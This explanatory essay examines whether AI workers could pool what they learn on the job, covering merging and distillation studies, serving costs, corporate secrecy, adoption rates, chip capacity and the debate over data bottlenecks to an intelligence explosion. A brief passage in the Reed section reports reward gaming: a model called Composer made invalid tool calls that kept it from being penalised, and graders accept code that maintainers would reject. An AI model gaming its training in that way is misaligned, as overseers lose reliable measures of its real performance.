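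How well direct merging works depends on how many models the developer combines. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained nine specialists from the same starting model, in subjects such as algebra, physics and code. They repeated this for models of different sizes, up to 72 billion weights, and tested 10,866 merged models. The average error across the nine subjects followed

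L(k) = L∞ + A/(k + b)

where k is the number of specialists in the merged model, L∞ is the error that would remain however many specialists went in, and A and b are constants fitted to the results. Five specialists brought about 85% of the improvement that all nine brought, and six brought about 90%. If b is close to zero, adding any number of further specialists could bring only about an eighth as much improvement as going from one specialist to nine.

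Patel guessed that returns would follow a power law in the number of copies. Under a simple power law, each doubling of that number would remove the same fraction of the remaining errors. This curve is less favourable because it levels off at L∞.

Wang and colleagues' explanation for the curve also implies that averaging dilutes rare lessons. Training changes the specialists partly in the same way and partly in different ways. Averaging keeps the shared changes and cancels out the differences, which is why adding specialists helps. With a very large number of specialists, only the average change is left. So if one copy in a million learns to recognise a rare kind of fraud, an equal average keeps only a millionth of the change that let it do so. The long-tail argument for a million AI workers requires that copy's discovery to reach all the others.

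The study's other results are more encouraging. The merged models performed almost as well as models trained jointly on all the data, and merging them took almost no computing. Larger models also needed fewer specialists to get near their best result. But Wang and colleagues trained the nine specialists themselves, all in the same way and on clearly separate subjects. They also merged models that other people had released, to check whether the pattern held when training was less uniform.

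Copies that had worked for different employers would be a less orderly set than the nine specialists. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested merging only on publicly released models. For each of four starting models, they took 12 versions trained for a variety of purposes and merged between two and 12 at a time. Only task arithmetic reliably beat the starting model, and its average gain was generally below 1%. The models were fairly small, with at most 8 billion weights. The 16 tests covered general abilities instead of each version's speciality, so the result is weak evidence about whether specialist skills survive merging, but better evidence against the idea that mixing many people's experience makes a model generally more capable.

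### Why separately trained copies interfere

The payroll and invoice copies interfered because they had changed w₁ by different amounts. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measures interference by this kind of disagreement between weight changes. The measure is zero if every copy makes the same change, but a change that only one copy makes counts as disagreement, even though it may encode the most useful lesson.

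Merging can also go wrong when the models agree. *When Shared Knowledge Hurts* (2026) finds that adding the models' changes together counts what they have in common several times. If learning raises the weight w₁ from 0 to 3 in each of two bookkeepers, adding both changes gives the merged model a w₁ of 6 instead of 3.

A million copies in one occupation would run into both problems. Most of what they learned would be the same, so adding their changes would overshoot badly. Averaging would fix that but nearly erase anything only a few of them had learned. More complex merging rules don't obviously help. One method, TIES, discards each model's smallest changes and then, for every weight, ignores changes in the less popular direction. This removes noise, but it could also remove something that only one copy had learned correctly.

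Copies may become harder to merge as each learns more on its own. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compares language specialists after 256 and 2,048 steps of training. The longer training raised the specialists' own accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9%, but the accuracy of the merged models fell by at least 2.4% with every merging method. Image models showed the same pattern. This suggests merging AI workers frequently, starting early, as federated averaging does, rather than waiting until each copy is an expert.

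Training one model on everybody's records avoids much of this, because each update can take all the tasks into account. *Model Merging* (2026) likewise says that joint training can coordinate knowledge that tasks share, while separately trained models may develop changes that damage one another when combined.

### Learning from specialist teachers

Distillation has done much better than merging in recent tests. In the version that AI developers now favour, the central model writes its own answer to a task. For each word, a specialist then gives the probabilities it would have assigned to the possible next words, and training moves the central model toward them. The gap between the two is

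D = Σ p · log(p/q)

where p is the central model's probability for a word, q is the specialist's, and the sum runs over all the possible words. Suppose that the central model is recording a pallet charge and gives "cost" and "deposit" a 50% chance each, while the bookkeeping specialist gives them 10% and 90%. D is then about 0.51. If training moves the central model to 20% and 80%, D falls to 0.04.

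The central model has to write the answers itself because it makes different mistakes from its teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a model trained only on specialists' answers gets no guidance once one of its own errors leads it into a situation the specialists never encounter.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, compared the methods directly in *Branch and Consolidate*. They trained six specialists from one model with 35 billion weights, in areas such as general reasoning, perception and business tasks that require tools. Then they tried to combine all six into a single model of the same size. The table shows how much of the specialists' average improvement each method kept.

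| Method | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Averaging the weights | 24% |
| Task arithmetic | 37% |
| TIES | 42% |
| Training on the specialists' correct answers | 11% |
| Basic distillation on the central model's own answers | 30% |
| Best earlier version of that distillation | 80% |
| Liang and colleagues' version | 97% |

Averaging made the model worse at general reasoning and at tasks that use tools. When Liang and colleagues gradually moved the weights from the original model's to each specialist's, business understanding improved almost immediately, but those two skills appeared only near the end, well past the point that averaging reaches.

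Their method still starts from the average, because a student that already resembles its teachers learns more from them. The student then practises mainly on tasks that a specialist can do and the original model can't. A frozen copy of the averaged model serves as an extra teacher, to stop the student drifting too far. Without this extra teacher, the share fell from 91% to 61% in the main stage of training. A short final stage repaired general reasoning and brought the total to 97%.

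This is the best evidence so far that separate AI workers could pool their skills, but the specialists had improved only modestly. The original model scored 70.1 on average and the specialists 73.7, so 97% of the improvement is about 3.5 points. Kuaishou also used private tests for four of the six areas. In a public setting with five specialists and a smaller model, the new method kept 97.5% of the improvement and the best earlier method kept 94.1%. Because the two results are close, they support distillation in general more than this particular method.

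Other developers use the technique on a similar scale. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists, each teaching only the tasks in its own field. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Solar Open 2 had twelve, each with 250 billion weights. The teachers didn't all fit on the chips at once, so the developers kept them in ordinary memory and loaded one at a time.

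Twelve teachers is far fewer than a million, but a developer wouldn't need a million. It could train one bookkeeping specialist on the records of all the bookkeeping copies, do the same for every other occupation, and then distil the specialists into one model. Liang and colleagues used 585 GPU-hours for six specialists, or about 100 each (a GPU is the kind of chip used to train AI). If computing time rose in proportion to the number of specialists, 1,000 occupations would take roughly 100,000 GPU-hours, which is ten hours on 10,000 chips. A leading AI company would need much more computing power because its models are much larger, but that probably isn't the main obstacle. Nobody has shown that one model can learn as well from a thousand specialists as from six.

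Some lessons also contradict each other for good reasons. One copy learns to record small tools as an expense and another learns to record them as assets, and both are right because their firms have different accounting policies. A central model that imitates both copies has to learn when each rule applies, which it can do only if the task includes some indication of which firm it is working for.

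A student of this kind mostly catches up with its teachers. Kuaishou's combined model beat one of its six specialists by about a point and scored slightly below the other five. Distillation can give one model the skills of many occupations, but if none of its teachers is better than the best humans, imitation alone is unlikely to make the student better than them. Any superhuman skill in an occupation would have to come from the experience that the specialists pool within it.

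### The price of a private version

If pooling is hard, or customers refuse it, each customer could have its own version of the model. That can be expensive, because Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 must process more than 2,400 pieces of text at once to run efficiently, and a single customer may not send that many.

To produce the next word, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, which takes about the same time whether they are serving one customer or thousands. Suppose reading the weights takes 24 milliseconds and the calculation for each piece of text takes a hundredth of a millisecond. With 2,400 pieces of text in progress, the calculations also take 24 milliseconds, so the chips are fully busy and produce 2,400 words in that time. With 240 pieces, reading the weights still takes 24 milliseconds but the chips produce only 240 words, so each word costs ten times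 as much.

By the same arithmetic, a lone user would pay 2,400 times as much per word. Patel's figure is lower, at 100 times or more, probably in part because DeepSeek V3 is a sparse model. It uses only some of its weights for each word, so it has fewer to read when serving a lone user. Even at 100 times, if an AI bookkeeper's computing costs 50 cents an hour on a shared model, a private version would cost the building firm $50 an hour, and the firm might do better to hire a person.

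The estimate is rough, and it applies only when learning from a customer changes all the model's weights. Thousands of customers can share one set of main weights if each has only a small adapter or a file of notes. A firm could save up its invoices and have the model process them overnight, though that wouldn't help an owner who needs an answer immediately. An employer with several thousand AI workers could use a private model's full capacity by itself, but small firms would have to settle for adapters and notes or join a shared model.

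Frequent updates add to the cost. Baseten, which runs models for Trajectory, points out that nearly every method for serving a model cheaply assumes that its weights stay the same. For example, a provider can save its calculations for a long document that many requests refer to, but they go out of date when the weights change. This is a real problem, although Baseten sells a solution to it.

### Firms that want to keep their lessons

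The economics of computing therefore encourage pooling, but competition often discourages firms from allowing it. Customers may choose a firm for its working knowledge. If the firm lets an AI company train a shared model on that knowledge, its rivals can use the same model.

Executives were saying so openly by July 2026. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warned that companies pay for AI and also give up the proprietary knowledge they reveal to make it useful (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns enterprises that AI labs are stealing their know-how*). Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, accused the leading AI companies of "stealing the weights & alpha of my business" (alpha is investors' slang for an edge over the market). The investor Tunguz, in *The harness is the new battleground*, quotes Karp and notes that he and Nadella are both partners and competitors of the companies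 they criticise. Both men have an interest in alarming customers, but customers have reason to keep their knowledge secret either way.

Federated averaging wouldn't satisfy a firm that wants to keep its methods private. It keeps the firm's data, such as invoices, on the firm's own computers, but it is designed to share what the model learned from that data. Distillation has the same drawback, since it transfers the firm's methods from the specialist copy to the central model. Pooling also spreads any copy's errors, and whatever it learned from malicious inputs, to all the others.

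Start-ups already sell models that learn from each customer without pooling what they learn. Devotion AI Labs, whose founders come from Cambridge and Google DeepMind, builds small models that learn how one organisation works and rewrite the requests its staff send to a larger model. Its co-founder Ian Murrin told Tech.eu that what the model learns about a client is "not pooled or shared with anyone else". Updating the small model takes little enough compute to do continuously, and the large one stays the same for everybody. This avoids most of the serving cost that Patel worried about. Devotion was still in talks with large European companies, so there is little evidence yet of how well this works.

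Much of what Devotion's models are supposed to learn would be useless to other firms, so those firms lose nothing if it stays private. Kevin Li, one of Devotion's founders, gives the example of knowing which of five conflicting data sources a company's finance team trusts.

Trajectory takes a similar view of ownership. Its co-founder Arjun Karanam said in the talk *Continual Learning* that the company wants every business to own its "experience layer". He also described sorting lessons by how widely they apply. If a tool keeps failing when an agent calls it in a certain way, every agent should learn this, so the lesson belongs in the model. If one user dislikes a feature, the lesson belongs in that user's notes. Other lessons belong to a whole organisation. This would solve the problem of the two firms' accounting rules if the software can classify each lesson correctly.

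Some pooling may take place through businesses that sell specialised AI. Decagon, which uses Trajectory's platform, makes AI customer-service agents for other companies. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) reports that the platform examines cases in which Decagon's AI gave up and passed the customer to a person, and uses them to prevent similar failures. A supplier like Decagon could in principle carry lessons from one client to the next, although contracts often restrict this. Karanam suggests getting round such contracts by generating artificial data that resembles the customers' data overall, and training on that. This should work for common patterns but is less promising for rare events, because an artificial example close enough to the real event to teach the lesson may also reveal whose event it was.

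An AI company doesn't need every firm's consent. It could offer the discounts that Patel expects, buy records from a few willing firms in each trade, or start an accounting business of its own. On Wright's 80% learning curve, a model with a tenth of an occupation's experience would still have nearly half the output per hour of a model with all of it. However, the firms most willing to share probably have the least to protect. A model that learned from them would know how an ordinary firm works, but not the methods that the best firms keep private.

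### If the learning stays private

Patel's conclusion that one model learns every job doesn't hold if every employer keeps what its AI learns to itself. A bank's model would learn only the bank's jobs, and a hospital's model only the hospital's. Superintelligence through breadth would then have to wait for an owner with enough different businesses, or for another way to get that breadth.

The prediction of economic transformation would be weakened much less, because copies could still pool their experience inside each employer. If the 80% curve held that far, each of 10,000 copies at one company would be about 19 times as productive as a copy that had learned alone for the same time. That is far below the 85 times for a million copies across the economy, but still an enormous gain. The building firm with its single bookkeeper would get none of it. Big employers would improve fastest, and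 the gap between them and small firms would probably widen.

The AI company's main model could still improve in the meantime through research, simulated practice and what some users agree to share. But the lessons customers had trained into the old model might not carry over to a new release, because an adapter made for one set of weights generally won't work with another. Even Liang and colleagues' method assumes that all the specialists started from the same model. A firm would have to keep its records and train again, or rely on written notes, which another model can read. The cost of retraining might lead some firms to keep an older model trained on their business instead of switching to a more capable one.

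## How fast AI workers could spread through the economy

Even if every employer agreed to share what its AI workers learn, a model could learn an occupation on the job only as fast as employers gave it the work. In the shipyard calculation, whether growth sped up depended on how strongly employers responded when AI workers improved. Informed guesses about how long AI would take to spread range from weeks to decades.

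### What the adoption figures count

In US Census Bureau surveys, about 18% of firms said they used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031, though adoption rarely grows at a constant rate. The share also doesn't measure how much work AI does for each firm, so a builder who asks a chatbot to word a letter counts as much as a bank that runs thousands of agents.

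In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their earnings. That share was no higher than a year earlier, even though the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were rolling out AI agents at scale had risen from 27% to 40%. The effect on earnings may have grown at companies that already reported one, but these figures wouldn't show that.

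OpenAI has around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). This is a poor measure of how many jobs AI does, because it includes people who only use AI for things like finding recipes.

The amount of text that AI processes is growing much faster than the number of firms using it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that the number of tokens Google processes grew about tenfold in a year, as did the total for all providers by one estimate. The share of firms using AI in the Census data grew at an annual rate of about 35%. Most of the growth in tokens therefore probably comes from heavier use, including automatic search summaries, rather than from more firms adopting AI.

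The model learns very little from this use because its weights stay frozen after release. Developers can train a later model on some of the records, as Cursor does, but a typical chat contains only a question and an answer, not the outcome. Firms that do record outcomes often refuse to share them. The adoption figures therefore show how many places a learning model could work in, but it could learn from only some of them.

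### Would employers be slow to take on a capable learner?

Patel's December essay argued that AI has had only a modest economic effect because the models can't do most of the work. He called the common explanation, that every technology takes a long time to spread, "cope". He expected companies to take on AI workers that could do the work much more easily than they hire people. Such an AI could read a company's messages and files within minutes and immediately acquire the skills of the AI workers already there. Companies hire people all the time even though they can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, and they wouldn't face that risk with another copy of a model that had already proved itself.

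Patel borrowed part of this argument from Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI that learns as the brain does. Byrnes pointed out that skilled, enterprising immigrants find a place in an economy almost immediately, and argued that an AI with their abilities would too. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that economists tend to expect people to have to develop and integrate AI for a new use, such as industrial design, while many AI researchers expect other AIs to do this. Byrnes expects that neither will be necessary, because the AI could learn the work itself, as people do. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design can work out how.

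Byrnes doesn't think that language models will ever become such an AI, so he can accept that they are spreading slowly. He also disagrees with Patel about what would happen once researchers find the right kind of learning algorithm. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will then take at most about 30 person-years of work, so he expects no wide deployment before superintelligence. This would be an intelligence explosion without recursive self-improvement, but AI workers such as bookkeepers would not contribute to it.

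The case for slow adoption relies on history. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, a 2024 essay, starts with Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712. Factories took more than 50 years to adopt engines widely, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries later. Electric motors appeared in the late 1800s but took about 50 years to transform factories. The essay guesses that AI will also take decades. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the paper *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will spread as slowly as other technologies.

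The steam engine is a better example for Patel, because early engines couldn't do many jobs. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a grindstone, and later engines were still too heavy for farm soil. The electric motor is stronger evidence for slow adoption, because the motors worked well enough but factories weren't laid out for them. Owners had lined up their machines along one central shaft, and to get the full benefit of electricity, they had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the building.

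One commenter on the essay replied that people had to do all of that redesigning, whereas a capable AI could do the engineering for its own adoption. Another, who runs the website Gwern.net, distinguished between technology that helps a worker and technology that replaces one. He had been asking artists about decorative capital letters, which might have cost thousands of dollars and taken months. When image generators became good enough, he gave up on the artists that same night. The job was very small, but it shows how quickly a buyer can switch when nothing else has to change.

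The comparison with immigrants has weaknesses too. One commenter doubted that the typical immigrant integrates in months, and thought that only a tiny elite move straight into important positions. Many jobs also require a licence, so even an able surgeon who moves abroad usually can't start operating right away. And immigrants join a few at a time, in firms already organised around human workers. A firm that suddenly had ten AI workers for every employee would have to change how it divides up and checks the work.

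Programming offers a partial test of how fast AI workers could spread, because AI is unusually good at it and it requires neither a licence nor a new building. In a 2025 survey cited by Epoch AI, about 47% of developers used AI every day. Meta's 85,000 employees reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about one million tokens of output per employee per day. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 needs 100,000 to one million tokens to do an hour of skilled work, so Meta's use would amount to one to ten hours of AI work per employee per day if none were wasted. Some surely was, but this is still very fast adoption for such a new technology.

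Robotaxis, by contrast, have spread slowly. Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver, yet after many years of development there are only about 4,000 of them, because Waymo has to buy cars, prepare for each city and get permission to operate. Patel is therefore probably right about office work that is done on a computer and requires no license, but too optimistic about physical or licensed work. His conclusion was about "every single job in the world", so it depends on the slower jobs too.

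Patel also cited AI companies' low revenue as evidence that AI lacks some abilities. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude lower, which overstates the gap. The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the main providers' combined annual revenue at about $90 billion in early 2026. Even if knowledge workers earn $50 trillion, that is about 550 times as much, or less than three orders of magnitude.

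Revenue also understates how much work AI does, because AI costs less than human labour. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 if a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does. A provider could therefore replace $100 worth of labour and record only a few dollars in sales. Patel expects revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, with people still doing plenty of knowledge work.

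### How many AI workers could the chips run?

Even if employers are willing to use AI workers, each worker needs computing power. Epoch AI estimated how much text all the Nvidia Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5. The estimates range from 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on how much the model has to read before it writes.

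To turn this into workers, we need to know how many tokens an hour of work takes. In METR's tests, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and one million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, according to Epoch AI. The number of AI workers that can run at once is then

N = 3,600 · T / h

T is the number of output tokens the chips produce each second, and h is the number of tokens an AI needs to do what a person does in an hour. The table shows the results.

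| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output tokens per second | Workers at once, if an hour's work takes 1 million tokens | Workers at once, if it takes 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 72 million | 720 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 22 million | 216 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 1.8 million | 18 million |

The middle row is about right for the average request from a coding agent. Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so including the other chips would multiply the figures by roughly 2.5. But companies also need chips for research and training, which took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. These two corrections nearly cancel out, so a reasonable ceiling for the end of 2025 is between 20 million and 200 million AI workers at any one time. Each could run around the clock, working about four times as many hours a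 week as a person with a full-time job.

This is a ceiling on work that the model can already do. Kimi K2.6 can't do most jobs, and a model capable of them might be much larger, which would reduce the number of AI workers. Debugging also isn't typical of office work. The whole calculation depends on the number of tokens needed for a unit of useful work, which *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* describes as poorly measured.

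Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the capacity in 2025 for about 7 million digital workers on an eight-hour day, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. One of its two methods used METR's tasks, and the other assumed that a person thinks about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate for the human brain gives only about 100,000 workers. 01.me estimates 6.8 million for the whole world, but one of its three methods starts from what customers currently pay, so the estimate partly reflects demand.

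Byrnes thinks a human-level AI of the right kind could run on something like a single gaming chip, and that by the time it exists there will be enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies. If so, the supply of chips would hardly limit deployment. But nobody has built such an AI, so the estimate is a guess about an unknown algorithm.

How the workers store what they learn could matter as much as the number of chips. The same chips support 40 times as many workers in the table's top row as in the bottom one. An AI bookkeeper that rereads months of notes before each task would be near the bottom. If training had put the same lessons into its weights, it would have much less to read. Keeping private weights for each customer would take extra computing resources, but if everybody shares one model, learning in the weights would make AI labour far more plentiful.

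Epoch AI expects inference capacity for a fixed model to grow about 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the number of AI workers in the table's middle row would reach three billion, not far short of the world's workforce, between early 2028 and the end of 2029. The lowest figure in the table would reach three billion around the start of 2032. The chip supply therefore prevents AI from suddenly taking over every job now, but wouldn't delay that for decades if it kept growing at this rate. Many of those jobs would also need robots.

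Demand for tokens seems to be growing even faster than supply. Epoch AI therefore expects the price of using the largest models to rise, and the companies that gain most from them to outbid others. Deployment would then start with well-paid work such as programming, and the pooled model would learn those occupations long before it learned tasks such as recognising macrophages in a small laboratory.

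Byrnes doesn't expect shortages to last. In the comments on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, he argued that people or AIs will design around any scarce component, and that off-grid solar panels can supply the electricity. Human-level computing needs no rare materials, since brains do it without them. The commenter he was answering thought much of this redesign would have to happen in sequence, however many AIs worked on it. The commenter's argument is stronger for the next few years, because we can't infer from brains how long it takes to build a new kind of chip factory.

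In the long run, chip production could determine how fast the whole economy grows. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI eventually does all the work that is essential to growth. Output then rises in proportion to computing power and labour, and the expansion of computing power drives growth.

### Broad automation or research?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of the gains from AI workers will come from their wide use across the economy, rather than from the few that do research and development (R&D).

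From 1988 to 2022, output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. Private R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this and public R&D perhaps as much again, together about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings. Much of the rest came from better management, learning by doing and the spread of known methods.

Erdil and Barnett then compare what would happen if AI added to ordinary labour or to research. Economists summarise the effect of labour on output, Y, as

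Y ∝ L^0.6

Doubling labour while everything else stays the same raises output by about 52%. Erdil and Barnett put the exponent for R&D at about a fifth of labour's, so doubling R&D would raise output by only about 9%. Even if research caused all the growth in output that extra capital and labour don't explain, they calculate that its exponent would be about 0.3, and doubling it would raise output by 23%. Firms also capture only part of the benefit of their own research, which gives them less reason to assign AI workers to it.

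Most research jobs are also hard to automate fully. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and only one of those six was among the five most important. They think that by the time AI can handle the rest, such as preparing tissue samples and directing studies, it will be able to do most other jobs too. But medical science is a weak guide to AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers.

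If they are right, growth could become very fast without a sudden breakthrough in a laboratory. Firms could reinvest their output in more AI workers as well as more machines, and a larger economy would also learn more by doing. Doubling all the inputs would therefore more than double output, so growth would accelerate, perhaps to ten times today's rate or higher, which would be 30% a year for an economy that now grows by 3%. People would see it coming, because AI would disrupt one kind of work after another for years or decades beforehand.

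The main reply, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, accepts much of the economics but argues that AI research is likely to be automated early. AI researchers earn so much that replacing them would save money even if the first AI workers are expensive to run. Their work is lightly regulated, and AI companies understand it better than any other job and own detailed records of it. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because a researcher with one brilliant idea and 20 bad ones can still be very valuable. A government worried about its rivals may also care more about AI, chips and weapons than about total output.

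So far, the timing of events fits the reply better. AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, when only about a fifth of American firms used AI. But Erdil and Barnett's claim was about automating research completely, and people still direct most of Anthropic's research, so this doesn't refute them. The two sides are also partly answering different questions, since broad deployment could earn most of the money while a small number of AI researchers produce most of the improvement in AI.

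Erdil and Barnett's explosion also doesn't depend on AI workers learning on the job. It comes mainly from having more of them, and Erdil and Barnett expect AI itself to improve mostly through more computing power. Their argument therefore supports economic transformation, but only weakly supports Patel's deployment-driven explosion. In their historical figures, learning by doing is one of several items that together account for less than a third of productivity growth. Pooling what AI workers learn could give learning by doing a much larger role than it has had among people, but there is no historical example of learning at work as the main source of growth.

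While chips are scarce, research and deployment compete for them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used more of its computing power for research and training than for serving users in 2024, and split it about evenly in 2025. OpenAI's total roughly quadrupled over the year, so its research computing power still at least doubled despite the shift towards deployment.

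## Can AI research in a data centre succeed without real-world deployment?

If AI companies automate their own research, they may not need their AI to learn on the job in other workplaces, at least at first. Automated researchers could search for a better learning algorithm inside a data centre, and companies would only have to deploy the finished learner in workplaces. Two essays from 2026 disagree about whether this is possible.

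Tom Reed and Tom Davidson both suppose that AI will at some point take over AI research, but they disagree about whether the resulting AI would soon be good at anything else. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that it would not. He doubts that it could cure Alzheimer's disease, design drones the size of mosquitoes or manage a Fortune 500 company. Davidson reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, which Forethought published in September 2026.

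### Why Reed expects a closed-off AI to get better only at tests

Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He first claims that AI becomes good at whatever it gets to practise. For example, a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam yet be far from able to practise law, and it can still lose at tic-tac-toe. AI companies fix such weaknesses one at a time. Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, says each task takes one engineer a week and targets one failure in a leading model. Reed thinks that if practice on some tasks made models good at many others, the companies would have shown this by now. He may be right about current methods, but automated researchers would be looking for new ones.

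Reed argues that for most work, AI has nothing to practise on. The internet has plenty of text about jobs but seldom records how people do them. Programming is an exception because the text is the work itself. The board game Dominion is more typical. Players have posted plenty of strategy advice online, and Anthropic's Claude can write persuasively about the game, but it isn't great at playing it. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, on chess commentary instead of chess games. He guesses that without the internet, getting AI to its current level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most occupations today are where programming would have been without the internet. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because even a very efficient learner needs something to learn from.

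This claim is too strong for some office jobs. The building firm's accounting software records every invoice, including the ones somebody later corrected, but the AI company can't see those records. Reed's claim is more convincing for work such as negotiation, where much of what matters never gets written down.

Reed gives two reasons to doubt that the company could simulate the missing experience. The first is that automated researchers couldn't tell whether a simulation was teaching the right thing. He reports that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real projects. A model can therefore raise its score without producing more code that maintainers would accept. The gap between scores and useful work could be much wider for a job that the researchers understand less well than programming.

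His other reason, which he calls speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. What customers want becomes known only when they choose, so their reaction to a product nobody has offered doesn't exist yet, and even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't reproduce it. Reed illustrates this with another board game, Twilight Imperium, which takes about 12 hours to play. He spends weeks planning his strategy alone, and about five minutes into the game his predictions are worthless because the other players do things he didn't expect. He thinks the same would happen to a superintelligence that had never left its data centre.

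He concludes from this that isolated self-improvement would mostly produce better test scores. Composer's invalid tool calls, which kept it from being penalised, are a small example.

The argument from markets is a good reason to doubt that an AI could succeed at its first attempt, but a weaker reason to doubt one that learns quickly from its mistakes. Human entrepreneurs don't know how customers will react either, and some of them work it out after a few launches. Reed's opponents couldn't simulate him any better than he could simulate them. If he played Twilight Imperium every week, he would presumably improve after a dozen games rather than a million. So the argument shows that AI needs some contact with the world, but not how much.

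Herbie Bradley, whose posts influenced Reed, makes a related point: AI companies will always need more contact with the world. He objects to treating an AI company as "a black box separate from the world" in which AI can improve without outside help. According to Reed, Bradley also suggested that the mix of tasks in the economy may change in response to AI. For example, once AI bookkeepers handle the routine invoices, the remaining work is disputes and odd cases, and last year's records no longer match the job. A company would have to keep deploying its models to find out what to teach them next.

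### Four shortages of data and why Davidson expects only delay

Davidson expects AI to improve through larger training runs until it matches human AI researchers, then to undergo a software intelligence explosion in a data centre, and then to learn the rest of the economy's jobs. Forethought considers four ways a shortage of data might prevent this.

The most obvious worry is that AI would need millions of examples from every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Davidson agrees that today's algorithms would need that many, but he argues that automated researchers would first invent an algorithm that learns from as little experience as a person does.

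A software explosion doesn't depend on ever more data, even if AI has so far improved by training on exponentially more data and this can't continue. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and data. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments.

The quality of data is a harder problem. At present AI companies can buy better examples from experts. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the experts, it would have to produce better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each one for much longer. Davidson believes this can work because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. That is true of mathematics and much of programming, but less so of jobs such as accounting, where a mistake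 may go unnoticed until a tax inspection.

Davidson calls the remaining shortage a paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invents a replacement, there will be no such material about it, and a handful of papers by the AI wouldn't teach the next model much. AI could therefore be worse at using the new technique even if the technique itself is better. Companies could make up for this by having AI write a large and varied set of examples, but this would take time and chips.

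Davidson thinks that the last two shortages would slow the explosion without stopping it from accelerating. In Forethought's example, AI without a shortage of data would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then one more month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage makes everything take 50% longer, the first stage takes six months and the second takes a month and a half, which is still much faster.

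This assumes that the shortage slows progress by the same proportion at every stage. The shortage could instead get worse as AI moves further beyond what people can check. In Davidson's example, it would have to make the second stage take six times as long before that stage stopped being faster than the first. If acceleration is weaker, a much smaller effect could cancel it. At a growth exponent of 1.1, each doubling takes only about 7% less time than the last, so progress would slow down if the shortage's effect grew by slightly more than 7% with each doubling.

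Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data, and that new algorithms may contribute less than people assume. If human experts supplied much of that data, past progress is a poor guide to what automated AI researchers could achieve without those experts. Davidson accepts that forecasts of a software explosion, including his own, may have been too aggressive for this reason. But he points out that in many fields the data have already been approaching the level of top experts, and progress in those fields may not have slowed. He would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the time the explosion takes.

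He is less confident that AI research can be automated soon, because there is plenty of data on programming but much less on research taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are worth trying. Reed puts more weight on this shortage of data. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he imagines that every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera and explains the job aloud. He expects that a company would first need months of such recordings, that its first attempt to train on them would fail, and that many small delays of this kind would add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a supplier of training environments to AI companies, told the magazine that human expertise limits how fast his firm can build them, and that companies that go too fast "just produce slop".

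A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether an accelerating explosion is possible before AI learns roughly as efficiently as people. Good research taste depends on recent results, and a fast-moving field produces few examples of each new idea. If AI needs thousands of examples to acquire taste, its taste will always be out of date. Davidson's paper suggests that people would keep doing the parts of research where data is scarce while AI did the rest. Without people, AI would have to check constantly and think far more. These workarounds might be enough to start an explosion, but human researchers would remain a bottleneck for longer.

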